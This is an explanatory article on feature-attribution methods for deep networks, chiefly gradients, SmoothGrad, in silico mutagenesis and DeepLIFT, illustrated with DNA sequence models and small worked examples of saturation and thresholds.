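# Importance scores for deep networks: saliency maps, DeepLIFT and their comparison on sequence models

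## What is an importance score for a sequence?

An importance score, also called an attribution, is a number that represents how much one feature of an input contributed to one prediction of a neural network. Suppose a network takes 200 letters of DNA and returns the probability that a certain protein binds there, and it returns 0.93 for one sequence. A scoring method gives each of the 200 letters a number. Ideally, the numbers are high for the few letters that the protein binds and near zero elsewhere. In a text the features are words, and in a time series they are the measurements at successive moments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a method as taking a model f and an input x with d features and returning a vector φ(f, x) of d numbers, which distributes the credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the features.

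Geneticists look for high-scoring letters that recur across many sequences, because these may reveal the patterns that a regulatory protein recognizes, including new ones. They also use scores to help rank genetic variants, since a patient's genome differs from a reference genome at millions of positions and only a few of the differences disrupt anything. Scores can also be used to detect a model that has learned the wrong thing. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, point out that a network may beat older methods by exploiting the technical biases of an experiment, in which case it may fail on data from another laboratory or sequencing technology. They warn, too, that a pattern that drives a model's prediction does not prove a biological mechanism; it takes an experiment to show that the cell works the same way.

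### Networks, ReLU and the logit

A neural network is a chain of simple operations. Its basic unit takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function g:

h = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c)

The most common choice of g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A layer consists of many such units side by side, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions are close to the measurements in a set of examples. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would compute a single weighted sum of its inputs, and most of the difficulties with importance scores would not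 arise.

A network that answers a yes-or-no question usually ends in a sigmoid, so that its output can be read as a probability. The value just before the sigmoid is the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 5 to about 0.993, and a logit of 10 to about 0.99995. When the network's evidence doubles from a logit of 5 to a logit of 10, the probability therefore rises by less than 0.01. With several classes, each class has its own logit, and a softmax replaces the sigmoid. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

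### DNA and text as numbers

A network takes numbers as input, so DNA letters must first be converted to numbers. The standard method is one-hot encoding, which gives each position four slots, for A, C, G and T, and puts a 1 in the slot of the letter present and a 0 in the other three. An A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and a G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A stretch of 200 letters becomes 800 numbers, of which 200 are ones. Replacing an A with a G changes two of these numbers, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. The network can also process intermediate values, such as a position that is nine tenths A and one tenth G, but these don't represent any real DNA sequence.

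Text has too many distinct words for four slots, so language models look up each word's vector in a table. A vector is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. A scoring method computes a score for every coordinate of the vector, but a single coordinate seldom means anything by itself, so the method usually adds these scores to get one number for the word.

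The patterns that matter most in regulatory DNA are motifs, which are short, variable patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which set out the DeepLIFT method, gives the example of the protein GATA1, which binds to words such as GATAA and GATTA. Because the letters vary, biologists write a motif as a table of probabilities, with one column for each position. To score how well a piece of DNA matches the motif, they divide each letter's probability under the motif by its probability in background DNA, take the logarithm of each ratio, and add up the results. If a motif has G at some position with probability 0.9, and G makes up 0.2 of the background, then a G there adds log₂(0.9/0.2), or about 2.2, to the score.

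A convolutional network, the type most common in early work on DNA, can compute this sum in its first layer. Each unit in that layer slides a small block of weights along the sequence. With one-hot input, the weighted sum at each position adds one weight for each letter present. The review *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction* reports that researchers have extracted such first-layer patterns and matched them with known motifs in JASPAR, an open database of binding profiles.

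Importance scores are needed partly because the motifs are often not present in the weights. According to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), first-layer units do not reliably learn motifs unless the network is designed to make them do so. Even when they do, a motif in the first layer may have little influence on the output, because its effect depends on the later layers. An importance score takes the entire network into account, from the letters to the prediction.

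### Three meanings of "important"

The word "importance" covers at least three different quantities, and they can disagree even in a model too simple to be called a network. Take

y = 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 2,

so that y = 2. Which input matters more?

Importance can mean sensitivity, which is how much the output changes relative to a tiny change in an input. This is the derivative, which is 3 for a and 1 for b. By this measure, a is three times as important as b, whatever their values.

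Importance can also mean how far the output moves when a specific new value replaces an input's current one. The score then depends on the replacement. Setting a to 1 raises y by 3 and setting b to 1 lowers it by 1, so a looks more important. If the replacement is 0 instead, b looks more important, because setting b to 0 lowers y by 2, while a is already 0 and y doesn't change.

An input's contribution is its share of the difference between the actual output and the output at a chosen reference input. If the reference is a = 0 and b = 0, the output there is 0 and the difference is 2. In this case b contributes 2 and a contributes 0. The contributions depend on the choice of reference. With a = 1 and b = 0 as the reference, a contributes −3 and b contributes 2, which add up to a difference of −1.

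None of these answers is wrong, because whether an absent input with a large weight, such as a, is important depends on what one wants to know. One-hot DNA has many such absent inputs, since three of the four slots at every position hold a zero. If a position holds an A, a large derivative in its G slot suggests that a G there would raise the prediction. This is useful for designing a sequence or assessing a mutation, but it doesn't explain the network's prediction for the sequence with the A.

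Gradient methods measure sensitivity, in silico mutagenesis measures the effect of changing the sequence, and DeepLIFT estimates contributions. Some of the disagreement among methods must come from these differences. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Methods with the same goal can also disagree because they use different references or handle nonlinear functions differently.

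The choice of output to explain also affects the contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a logit equal to x₁ + x₂, followed by a sigmoid. In the reference, both inputs are 0 and the probability is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, but the two inputs split the increase equally, so x₁'s score falls to 0.25 even though its value has doubled. Its contribution to the logit rises from 50 to 100, as one would expect, which is why Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit. With a softmax, they also subtract an input's mean contribution to all classes from its contribution to each class, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

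### In silico mutagenesis and its cost

In silico mutagenesis is the most direct way to find how changing a sequence affects a network's prediction. It replaces the letters of the sequence one at a time, runs the network on every altered sequence, and records how far each prediction departs from the original. It is a computational version of saturation mutagenesis, a laboratory experiment in which biologists build the mutants and measure what they do. Koo and Ploenzke call in silico mutagenesis the gold standard for explaining single sequences in genomics.

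Suppose the logit is 2.0 for a sequence with a G at position 50, and falls to 1.2 with an A there, 1.4 with a C and 1.9 with a T. The effects of the three mutations are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.1. These are the numbers to use for ranking variants. To get a single score per position, the usual practice, according to Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, is to subtract the mean effect over all four letters from each letter's effect, counting the effect of the letter already present as zero. The mean here is −0.375, so the G gets a score of +0.375. A positive score means that the average alternative would lower the prediction.

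The procedure needs no derivatives and no reference sequence beyond the original, and its results are easy to state. However, it can miss important motifs. If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and the network needs only one, destroying either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant. This is a case of saturation, which also affects gradients.

Its other drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each position has three alternative letters, so a sequence of length L requires 3L altered sequences, each with its own forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output. A 200-letter sequence needs 600 passes, plus one for the original. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* mutated only 80 positions of each promoter, the stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, and still needed 240 altered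 sequences per promoter. A gradient takes far less computation. After one forward pass, a single backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers and gives the derivatives for all 800 inputs. DeepLIFT also computes its contributions in one backward pass.

The computation adds up quickly with modern models. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts gene activity from DNA, reads up to 2²⁰ letters, a little over a million, and full mutagenesis of an input of that length would take more than three million passes. People score selected variants instead, but this still takes a lot of computation. In *ShiftCache*, Barazandeh, Banka and Lugo-Martinez (2026) note that a genome-wide catalogue made with AlphaGenome covers over 100 million insertions and deletions, with three full passes for each.

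*fastISM*, by Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje, avoids some of the repetition in convolutional networks by recomputing only the values inside the network that the altered letter can affect. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle this way because they shift all the DNA after them. Barazandeh and colleagues handle the shift by storing the network's intermediate results for shifted copies of the original sequence. Their program ran 3.5 to 6.5 times faster than ordinary evaluation when many variants shared one window of DNA, but only 1.36 times faster when each variant had its own window.

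A faster, approximate method estimates the effects of mutations from the gradient. If the network were linear, the effect of turning an A into a G would be the derivative in the G slot minus the derivative in the A slot, and one backward pass would supply all 3L effects. Sasse and colleagues tested the approximation on a network that predicts how accessible a 251-letter piece of DNA is in 81 cell types. Over 9,158 sequences, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.7 with the effects computed by mutagenesis. For 1,000 sequences of 1,000 letters each, mutagenesis took about 2,383 seconds and the estimate took under 11.

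Sasse and colleagues trained the same network again from different random starting weights, and the true mutagenesis scores of two such networks correlated at only 0.58. The shortcut's correlation of 0.7 with the true scores is higher, which suggests that it is a good estimate. The low correlation between networks is also a reason not to treat one network's scores as facts about the genome.

The agreement between estimate and mutagenesis also changed during training. It peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data and had fallen to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best on sequences it had not seen. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple additive effects early and later learns nonlinear ones, which a derivative taken at a single point cannot capture.

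## What does a gradient measure, and when does it mislead?

The gradient of a network's output is the list of its derivatives with respect to every input value, so it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Gradients require the least computation of any importance score, and most early scoring methods for deep networks are variants of them. They can also be badly misleading, in ways that we can reproduce in networks of one or two units.

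### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to find which pixels of an image matter to a classifier. They started from a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any particular image x⁰ it behaves approximately like a linear model:

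S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰

Here S is the logit of the class in question. A saliency map displays the absolute value of each wᵢ. For a colour pixel, which has red, green and blue values, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute derivatives. They interpreted the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the class score most, and expected them to lie on the object.

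Saliency maps can locate objects to a useful extent. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images with labels for what each image showed but not where. They took the top 5% of pixels in a saliency map as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A colour-based program then filled in the rest, because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to learning from image labels.

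Taking the absolute value of a derivative discards its sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, possibly because a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, so brightening it can count for or against "ball" depending on the scene. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, they found the sign informative. DNA is more like the digits, because a negative derivative for the letter present probably means that the letter lowers the prediction, which a biologist would want to know. Keeping only the largest derivative at each position is also a poor choice for DNA, because a position that holds an A could get a high score solely from the derivative for G.

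### Gradient × input

Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives the score gradient × input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is wᵢxᵢ, exactly what the input adds to the output. In a nonlinear network, the product estimates how much the output would fall if xᵢ became zero, assuming the derivative stayed constant along the way. If the reference is not zero, xᵢ minus its reference value takes the place of xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, points out that with one-hot DNA, the multiplication sets the scores for the three absent letters at each position to zero and leaves the derivative for the letter present.

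Multiplying by the input also has a drawback, because an input of zero always gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They add that gradient × input tends to produce sharper pictures than the gradient alone, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge in the image will appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

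### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

Two other methods change how the backward pass treats ReLUs. In an ordinary backward pass, a signal of 1 starts at the output and travels down through the layers, and each connection multiplies it by a weight. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its input z was positive in the forward pass and 0 otherwise, so it passes the backward signal R unchanged in the first case and blocks it in the second.

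Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, proposed the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image activated a particular unit. They set all the other units in its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, down to the pixels. They reasoned that the reconstructed signal shouldn't be negative, since a ReLU's output never is. At every ReLU, they therefore replaced negative values with zero. For example, one unit responded to a set of photographs with little in common, and its reconstructions showed that it was detecting the grass in the background.

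Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet as an approximate inverse of the network, but Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the gradient except at the ReLUs. There it blocks the backward signal R wherever R is negative, regardless of the ReLU's input z. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined this rule with the gradient's to get guided backpropagation, which passes the signal only where both z and R are positive. The deconvnet relies on positions recorded in max-pooling layers, and they wanted a method for networks without those layers. Guided backpropagation gave them sharp images where the deconvnet failed.

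| Input z in forward pass | Signal R from above | Gradient passes down | Deconvnet passes down | Guided backpropagation passes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, evidence against a prediction disappears. Suppose y = max(0, a) − max(0, b), where a measures how well a sequence matches the motif of a protein that switches a gene on, and b does the same for a protein that switches it off. With a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b. The signal passed back to b's ReLU is −1, which the deconvnet and guided backpropagation replace with 0, so the second motif appears not to matter.

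The same rule can hide evidence in favour of a prediction. If y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i) and i = 0.4, raising i raises y, and the derivative is (−1) × (−1) = 1. However, both methods give i a score of 0, because the backward signal is −1 when it reaches the ReLU and is set to zero before the second multiplication can make it positive. Both methods can still produce negative scores, because a signal that turns negative at a weight below the lowest ReLU passes through no further ReLU.

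*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant of guided backpropagation in which a pixel is prominent only if it connects to the output by some path on which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. The resulting maps contain many more zeros than an ordinary gradient, which helps to explain why they look so clean. But clean maps are not necessarily good explanations. When Smilkov and colleagues compared methods on images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation seemed the weakest at separating the evidence for each object. They left the cause open, but the loss of negative signals may be part of it, since a feature that counts for "cat" and against "dog" would otherwise have opposite signs in the two maps.

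### Saturation

The previous section mentioned a network that needs only one of two copies of a motif. Shrikumar and colleagues reduce this situation to a network with two inputs and one ReLU:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

If both inputs are 0, then h = 1 and y = 0. If both are 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so h = 0 and y = 1. The inputs produced this output, since it would be 0 without them. But h stays at 0 for any small change in either input, so its derivative with respect to each is 0. The derivative of y with respect to h is −1, and multiplying the two derivatives gives a gradient of 0 for both inputs. Gradient × input is therefore 0 as well. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also give scores of 0, because the signal passed back to the ReLU is negative and both methods set negative signals to 0.

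In silico mutagenesis also fails to detect that these inputs matter. If i₁ is set to 0 while i₂ stays at 1, the ReLU's input is exactly 0, so h stays at 0 and y stays at 1. The output changes only when both inputs are set to 0. One could test mutations in pairs, but a 200-letter sequence has 19,900 pairs of positions with nine double mutants each, which makes 179,100 altered sequences instead of the 600 for single mutations. Testing pairs would also fail if the network needed only one of three copies.

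Gradients can be flat even without redundant inputs. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) discusses the one-input function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, but setting x to 0 lowers F from 1 to 0. A perturbation test therefore detects the input's effect here, while the gradient still does not.

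Gradients can also mislead when the derivative is small but not zero. Sarpong and Commey give the smooth function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its derivative at x = 1 is 5·exp(−5), or about 0.034. Gradient × input has the same value there, which is less than a twentieth of the rise. At x = 0.2 the function has risen by only 0.632, but gradient × input is 0.368, about eleven times higher than at x = 1. Ranking by gradient × input would therefore put a feature with a smaller effect above one with a larger effect. Sigmoid and tanh functions flatten out in the same way at both ends.

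In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on generated 200-letter DNA sequences to distinguish those containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. For one sequence that the network classified correctly, gradient × input highlighted CAGATG but missed GATA, while DeepLIFT, which compares a unit's output with its reference value, found both. This example illustrates the failure but does not show how common it is, since it is a single sequence from a paper introducing the competing method.

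### Thresholds

Gradients can also produce scores that are too high. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10, so that y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output, the derivative and gradient × input are all 0. At x = 11, the output is only 1, but the derivative is 1, so gradient × input is 11. The score jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x crosses the threshold, although the output rises only slightly above 0.

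The missing 10 is in the bias. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network's output is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant determined by the biases. The gradient × input scores add up to only the weighted sum. In this example, the input gets 11 and the bias gets −10, which add up to the correct output of 1. A map of the inputs shows only the 11, whereas DeepLIFT would give the input a score of 1.

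The effect can distort comparisons between motifs. Suppose one unit detects a six-letter motif with a weight of 2 for each correct letter and a bias of −10. A perfect match gives 12 − 10 = 2, and five correct letters give 0. A second unit detects another six-letter motif with a weight of ⅓ for each correct letter and no bias, so a perfect match also gives 2. If the network adds the two outputs, each motif raises the prediction by 2. Gradient × input, however, assigns a total of 12 to the letters of the first motif and 2 to the letters of the second. The first unit is more selective, but its motif contributes the same amount to the prediction.

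### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region where no ReLU switches, and it jumps at the borders between regions. With enough layers, the jumps can become so frequent that the gradients at nearby inputs have little relation to each other. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is independent of the last.

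They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. This is because a derivative is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path counts only if every ReLU along it is active. With random weights, about half the ReLUs in a layer are active for one input, and about a quarter are active for both of two inputs. So only about half the paths through a layer that are active for one input are also active for the other, and the shared fraction halves with every layer. After ten layers the correlation is below 0.001.

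The result depends heavily on the network's design. Many deep networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Balduzzi and colleagues found that with skip connections and suitable normalization and rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. They predicted a correlation of about 0.7 for a particular 100-layer network. Their proofs apply to untrained networks with random weights, and they expected shattering to decrease as a network learns.

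Smilkov and colleagues found more direct evidence in a trained network. They took a photograph that an Inception image classifier recognized and moved it in small steps towards a slightly noisy copy that looked identical. The classifier labeled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) still names irregular gradients as the root cause of unstable maps, and notes that standard training does nothing to keep the gradient with respect to the input regular.

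SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Smilkov et al. recommended adding noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the input. The method therefore needs about 50 backward passes instead of one. According to Sarpong and Commey, the average of the copies' gradients estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the network's mean output over all noisy versions of the input. This no longer holds if one averages the gradients' absolute values.

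In the threshold example, averaging smooths the jump in the gradient. With σ = 1, the averaged derivative of max(0, x − 10) is the probability that the noisy input exceeds 10, which is 0.46 at x = 9.9, 0.50 at x = 10 and 0.54 at x = 10.1. Averaging helps much less with saturation. In the two-input network at i₁ = i₂ = 1, the gradient is nonzero only where the inputs sum to less than 1. With σ = 0.15, that happens in about one noisy copy in a million, so an average over 50 copies will almost certainly be zero. Larger noise would produce more copies with a nonzero gradient, but the score would then describe inputs very unlike the original.

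There is little evidence that SmoothGrad gives better explanations as well as better pictures. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient, but they had no ground truth. Myana and colleagues used an insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of score, highest first, and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence returns. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on all six networks in their main test. However, they were promoting their own method. They also left out the plain gradient, so the test cannot show whether smoothing improved on it.

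The noise can also push the input outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to SmoothGrad maps, and estimates that it makes up as much as 12.6% of them. The problem is worse for one-hot DNA, because practically every noisy copy is a mixture of letters that corresponds to no sequence.

### The case for gradients

A noisy saliency map may not be wrong. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels may be central to how the network decides, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still leaves open whether the noise reflects something the model has learned or a limitation of the method. Part of the noise does depend on the model, because networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs often have sharper and sparser gradients, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency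 Maps* (2026). A noisy map from an ordinary network may therefore accurately reflect irregularities in the function the network computes.

The defence also applies to saturation. In the two-input network with both inputs at 1, the zero gradient correctly shows that a small change in i₁ would not affect the output. An engineer who wants to know whether a slightly inaccurate sensor could alter a prediction needs this information, and a contribution score of 0.5 for each input would not provide it. Gradient × input also gives the correct result for the larger change of setting i₁ alone to 0, which has no effect. It is wrong only as a measure of what the two inputs have jointly produced.

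This defence applies better to the gradient than to gradient × input. Gradient × input is inaccurate in two of the examples as an estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero. It predicts a fall of 0.034 for the smooth function at x = 1, where the true fall is 0.993, and a fall of 11 for the ReLU at x = 11, where the true fall is 1. Shrikumar and colleagues have a different objection to the plain gradient, that it describes how the output behaves only at one specific input and not over a range of inputs.

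Their objection is stronger for DNA than for images or sensor readings. Pixels and sensor readings can change by tiny amounts, but the smallest possible change to a DNA sequence replaces a whole letter, and a ReLU may switch on or off anywhere between the original input and the changed one. The derivative is therefore useful to a geneticist mainly as a rough estimate of the effect of a substitution, which is how Sasse and colleagues used it.

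## How does DeepLIFT divide a prediction among the inputs?

DeepLIFT compares the network's output for an input with its output for a reference input, which the user chooses as neutral, and divides the difference among the input features. Gradient methods use the slope of the network's function at one point, while DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes, so it can give an input a score even where the slope is zero.

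The algorithm first runs the network on the reference input and stores the value of every unit. It then runs the network on the actual input and computes each unit's difference from reference, Δx = x − x⁰, where x is the unit's value on the actual input and x⁰ is its value on the reference. Finally, it works backward from the output to the input features, assigning each unit a share of the output's difference. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image as the reference. For DNA, one of their references had the background frequencies of the four letters at every position.

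The contributions have to satisfy an equation that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta:

C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

Here t is the output being explained, and C(xᵢ, t) is the contribution of xᵢ to t's difference from reference. If a network's logit is 3.2 for a DNA sequence and −1.0 for the reference, the contributions of all the letters must add up to 4.2. The equation also applies to the units of a hidden layer if t can be computed from their values alone. A negative contribution means that the input lowered the output relative to the reference, so it can matter as much as a positive one.

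Summation-to-delta fixes only the total of the scores, so a method that gave all 4.2 to the first letter would also satisfy it. Sarpong and Commey point out that several methods preserve a total of this kind and differ only in how they distribute it. DeepLIFT's individual scores therefore depend on its rules for dividing a difference at each layer.

### Multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT passes multipliers backward through the network. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the input's difference from its reference:

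m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

Like a derivative, DeepLIFT's multiplier is a change in output per unit of change in input, but it is measured over the whole distance from the reference to the actual value.

Suppose inputs x₁, …, xₙ feed into hidden units y₁, …, yₖ, which feed into an output z. Shrikumar and colleagues combine the multipliers of the two steps with a chain rule:

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

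Multiplying both sides by Δxᵢ and adding up over all the inputs shows that this preserves the total. For each hidden unit, the terms Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ) add up to Δyⱼ, because summation-to-delta holds at that unit. This leaves the sum of Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z), which is Δz.

Unlike the chain rule for derivatives, which is a theorem, the chain rule for multipliers is a definition. Shrikumar and colleagues chose it because it is consistent with summation-to-delta, and in their 2016 paper they explained it in terms of inheritance. If a hidden unit accounts for 40% of the output's difference, and an input accounts for half of the hidden unit's difference, the input inherits 20% of the output's difference through that unit. This is a natural way to divide credit, but other ways would also give the right total.

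The chain rule lets DeepLIFT use the same backward pass as an ordinary gradient, with multipliers in place of derivatives. To do this, Captum, a library of scoring methods for PyTorch, runs the actual and reference inputs together in one batch. During the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function with a ratio of differences. It then multiplies each feature's result by that feature's difference from reference.

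### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

A network alternates between weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and each needs its own multipliers. For a weighted sum y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the difference from reference is

Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ

so the natural contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. This is the Linear rule. The bias b is the same in both forward passes and cancels out, so it never gets a contribution.

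A nonlinear function such as a ReLU or a sigmoid takes a single input. If h = f(z), the whole of Δh must come from z, and the multiplier is

m(z, h) = Δh / Δz

This is the Rescale rule. The multiplier is the slope of the straight line that joins the reference point to the actual point on a graph of f. For a ReLU, the multiplier is 1 if z is positive in both forward passes, 0 if z is negative in both, and between 0 and 1 if z crosses zero. For instance, when z goes from −10 to 2, the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/12, or ⅙.

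Together, the two rules divide a unit's difference Δh among its inputs in proportion to the terms wᵢΔxᵢ. If a unit has two inputs whose terms are 3 and 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of Δh, whatever the nonlinear function.

When z is very close to its reference value, computing Δh / Δz requires dividing one tiny number by another, which a computer does inaccurately. The ratio approaches the derivative of f as Δz approaches zero, so the derivative can replace it. Captum uses the derivative by default when |Δz| is below 10⁻¹⁰.

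### Saturation and thresholds with Rescale

The saturating network from the previous section had two inputs and one ReLU, with h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) and y = 1 − h. Its gradient was zero for both inputs at i₁ = i₂ = 1. With a reference of i₁ = i₂ = 0, the two forward passes give these values:

| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
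| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from h to y is the weight −1. At the ReLU, the Rescale rule gives (−1)/(−2) = ½, where the derivative would be 0. The multiplier from each input to z is the weight −1. The product is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each input has a difference of 1, so each contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to Δy = 1. (Shrikumar and colleagues write that the derivative of y with respect to h is zero here, but this is a slip. That derivative is −1, and the zero occurs at the ReLU.)

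Each input's score depends on how many inputs are redundant. If a third input with the same weight were also 1, the ReLU's input would change by −3, the multiplier would be ⅓, and each input would get a third of the total. One copy of a motif may therefore score low only because the sequence contains other copies.

A DeepLIFT score can also differ from the effect of setting the input to its reference value. In the saturating network, setting i₁ alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged, yet i₁ gets a score of 0.5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes the contribution as this effect, which is accurate for a linear model but not for this network.

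In the threshold example, y = max(0, x − 10), a reference of x = 0 gives the ReLU an input of −10 and an output of 0. At x = 9.9 the output is still 0, so the multiplier and the contribution are 0. At x = 11 the ReLU's input has risen by 11 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/11. The contribution is 11 × 1/11 = 1, whereas gradient × input gives 11. As x crosses 10, the DeepLIFT score rises gradually from 0 instead of jumping.

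The same calculation corrects the comparison of two six-letter motifs from the previous section. The more selective unit had a weight of 2 for each correct letter and a bias of −10, and the other had a weight of ⅓ and no bias. If the reference is all zeros, a perfect match raises the input to the selective unit's ReLU from −10 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The multiplier is therefore 2/12 = ⅙, and each letter contributes 2 × ⅙ = ⅓. The other unit's multiplier is 1, so each letter also contributes ⅓. Both motifs get a total of 2, which is what each adds to the output, while gradient × input gave them 12 and 2.

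The biases cause the whole difference in these two examples. Without biases, and with a reference of zeros, every ReLU has a reference input of 0, and the ratio Δh / Δz equals the derivative. Rescale then gives the same scores as gradient × input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) states this equivalence for any nonlinear function that is 0 at 0, given a reference of zeros. The threshold example shows that the biases must also be zero.

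### Inputs that cancel each other

Rescale has a weakness that appears when a positive and a negative term meet in the same unit. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

z = i₁ − i₂, h = max(0, z), o = i₁ − h = min(i₁, i₂)

A network that predicts binding only when two motifs are both present computes something similar, because the weaker motif limits the output. Let i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with both equal to 0 in the reference. Then z = 2, h = 2 and o = 1. These are also the differences from reference, since all the reference values are 0.

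At the ReLU, Rescale gives a multiplier of 2/2 = 1, so i₁ contributes 3 to h and i₂ contributes −1. The output is i₁ minus h, so i₁ contributes 3 − 3 = 0 to o and i₂ contributes 1. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output to i₂, although setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

The credit can also switch abruptly. With i₂ = 1, lowering i₁ from 1.01 to 0.99 changes the contribution of i₁ from 0 to 0.99 and that of i₂ from 1 to 0, though the output hardly changes. Rescale removes the jump that a bias causes in gradient × input, but this jump remains because the ReLU's reference input lies at the point where its slope changes.

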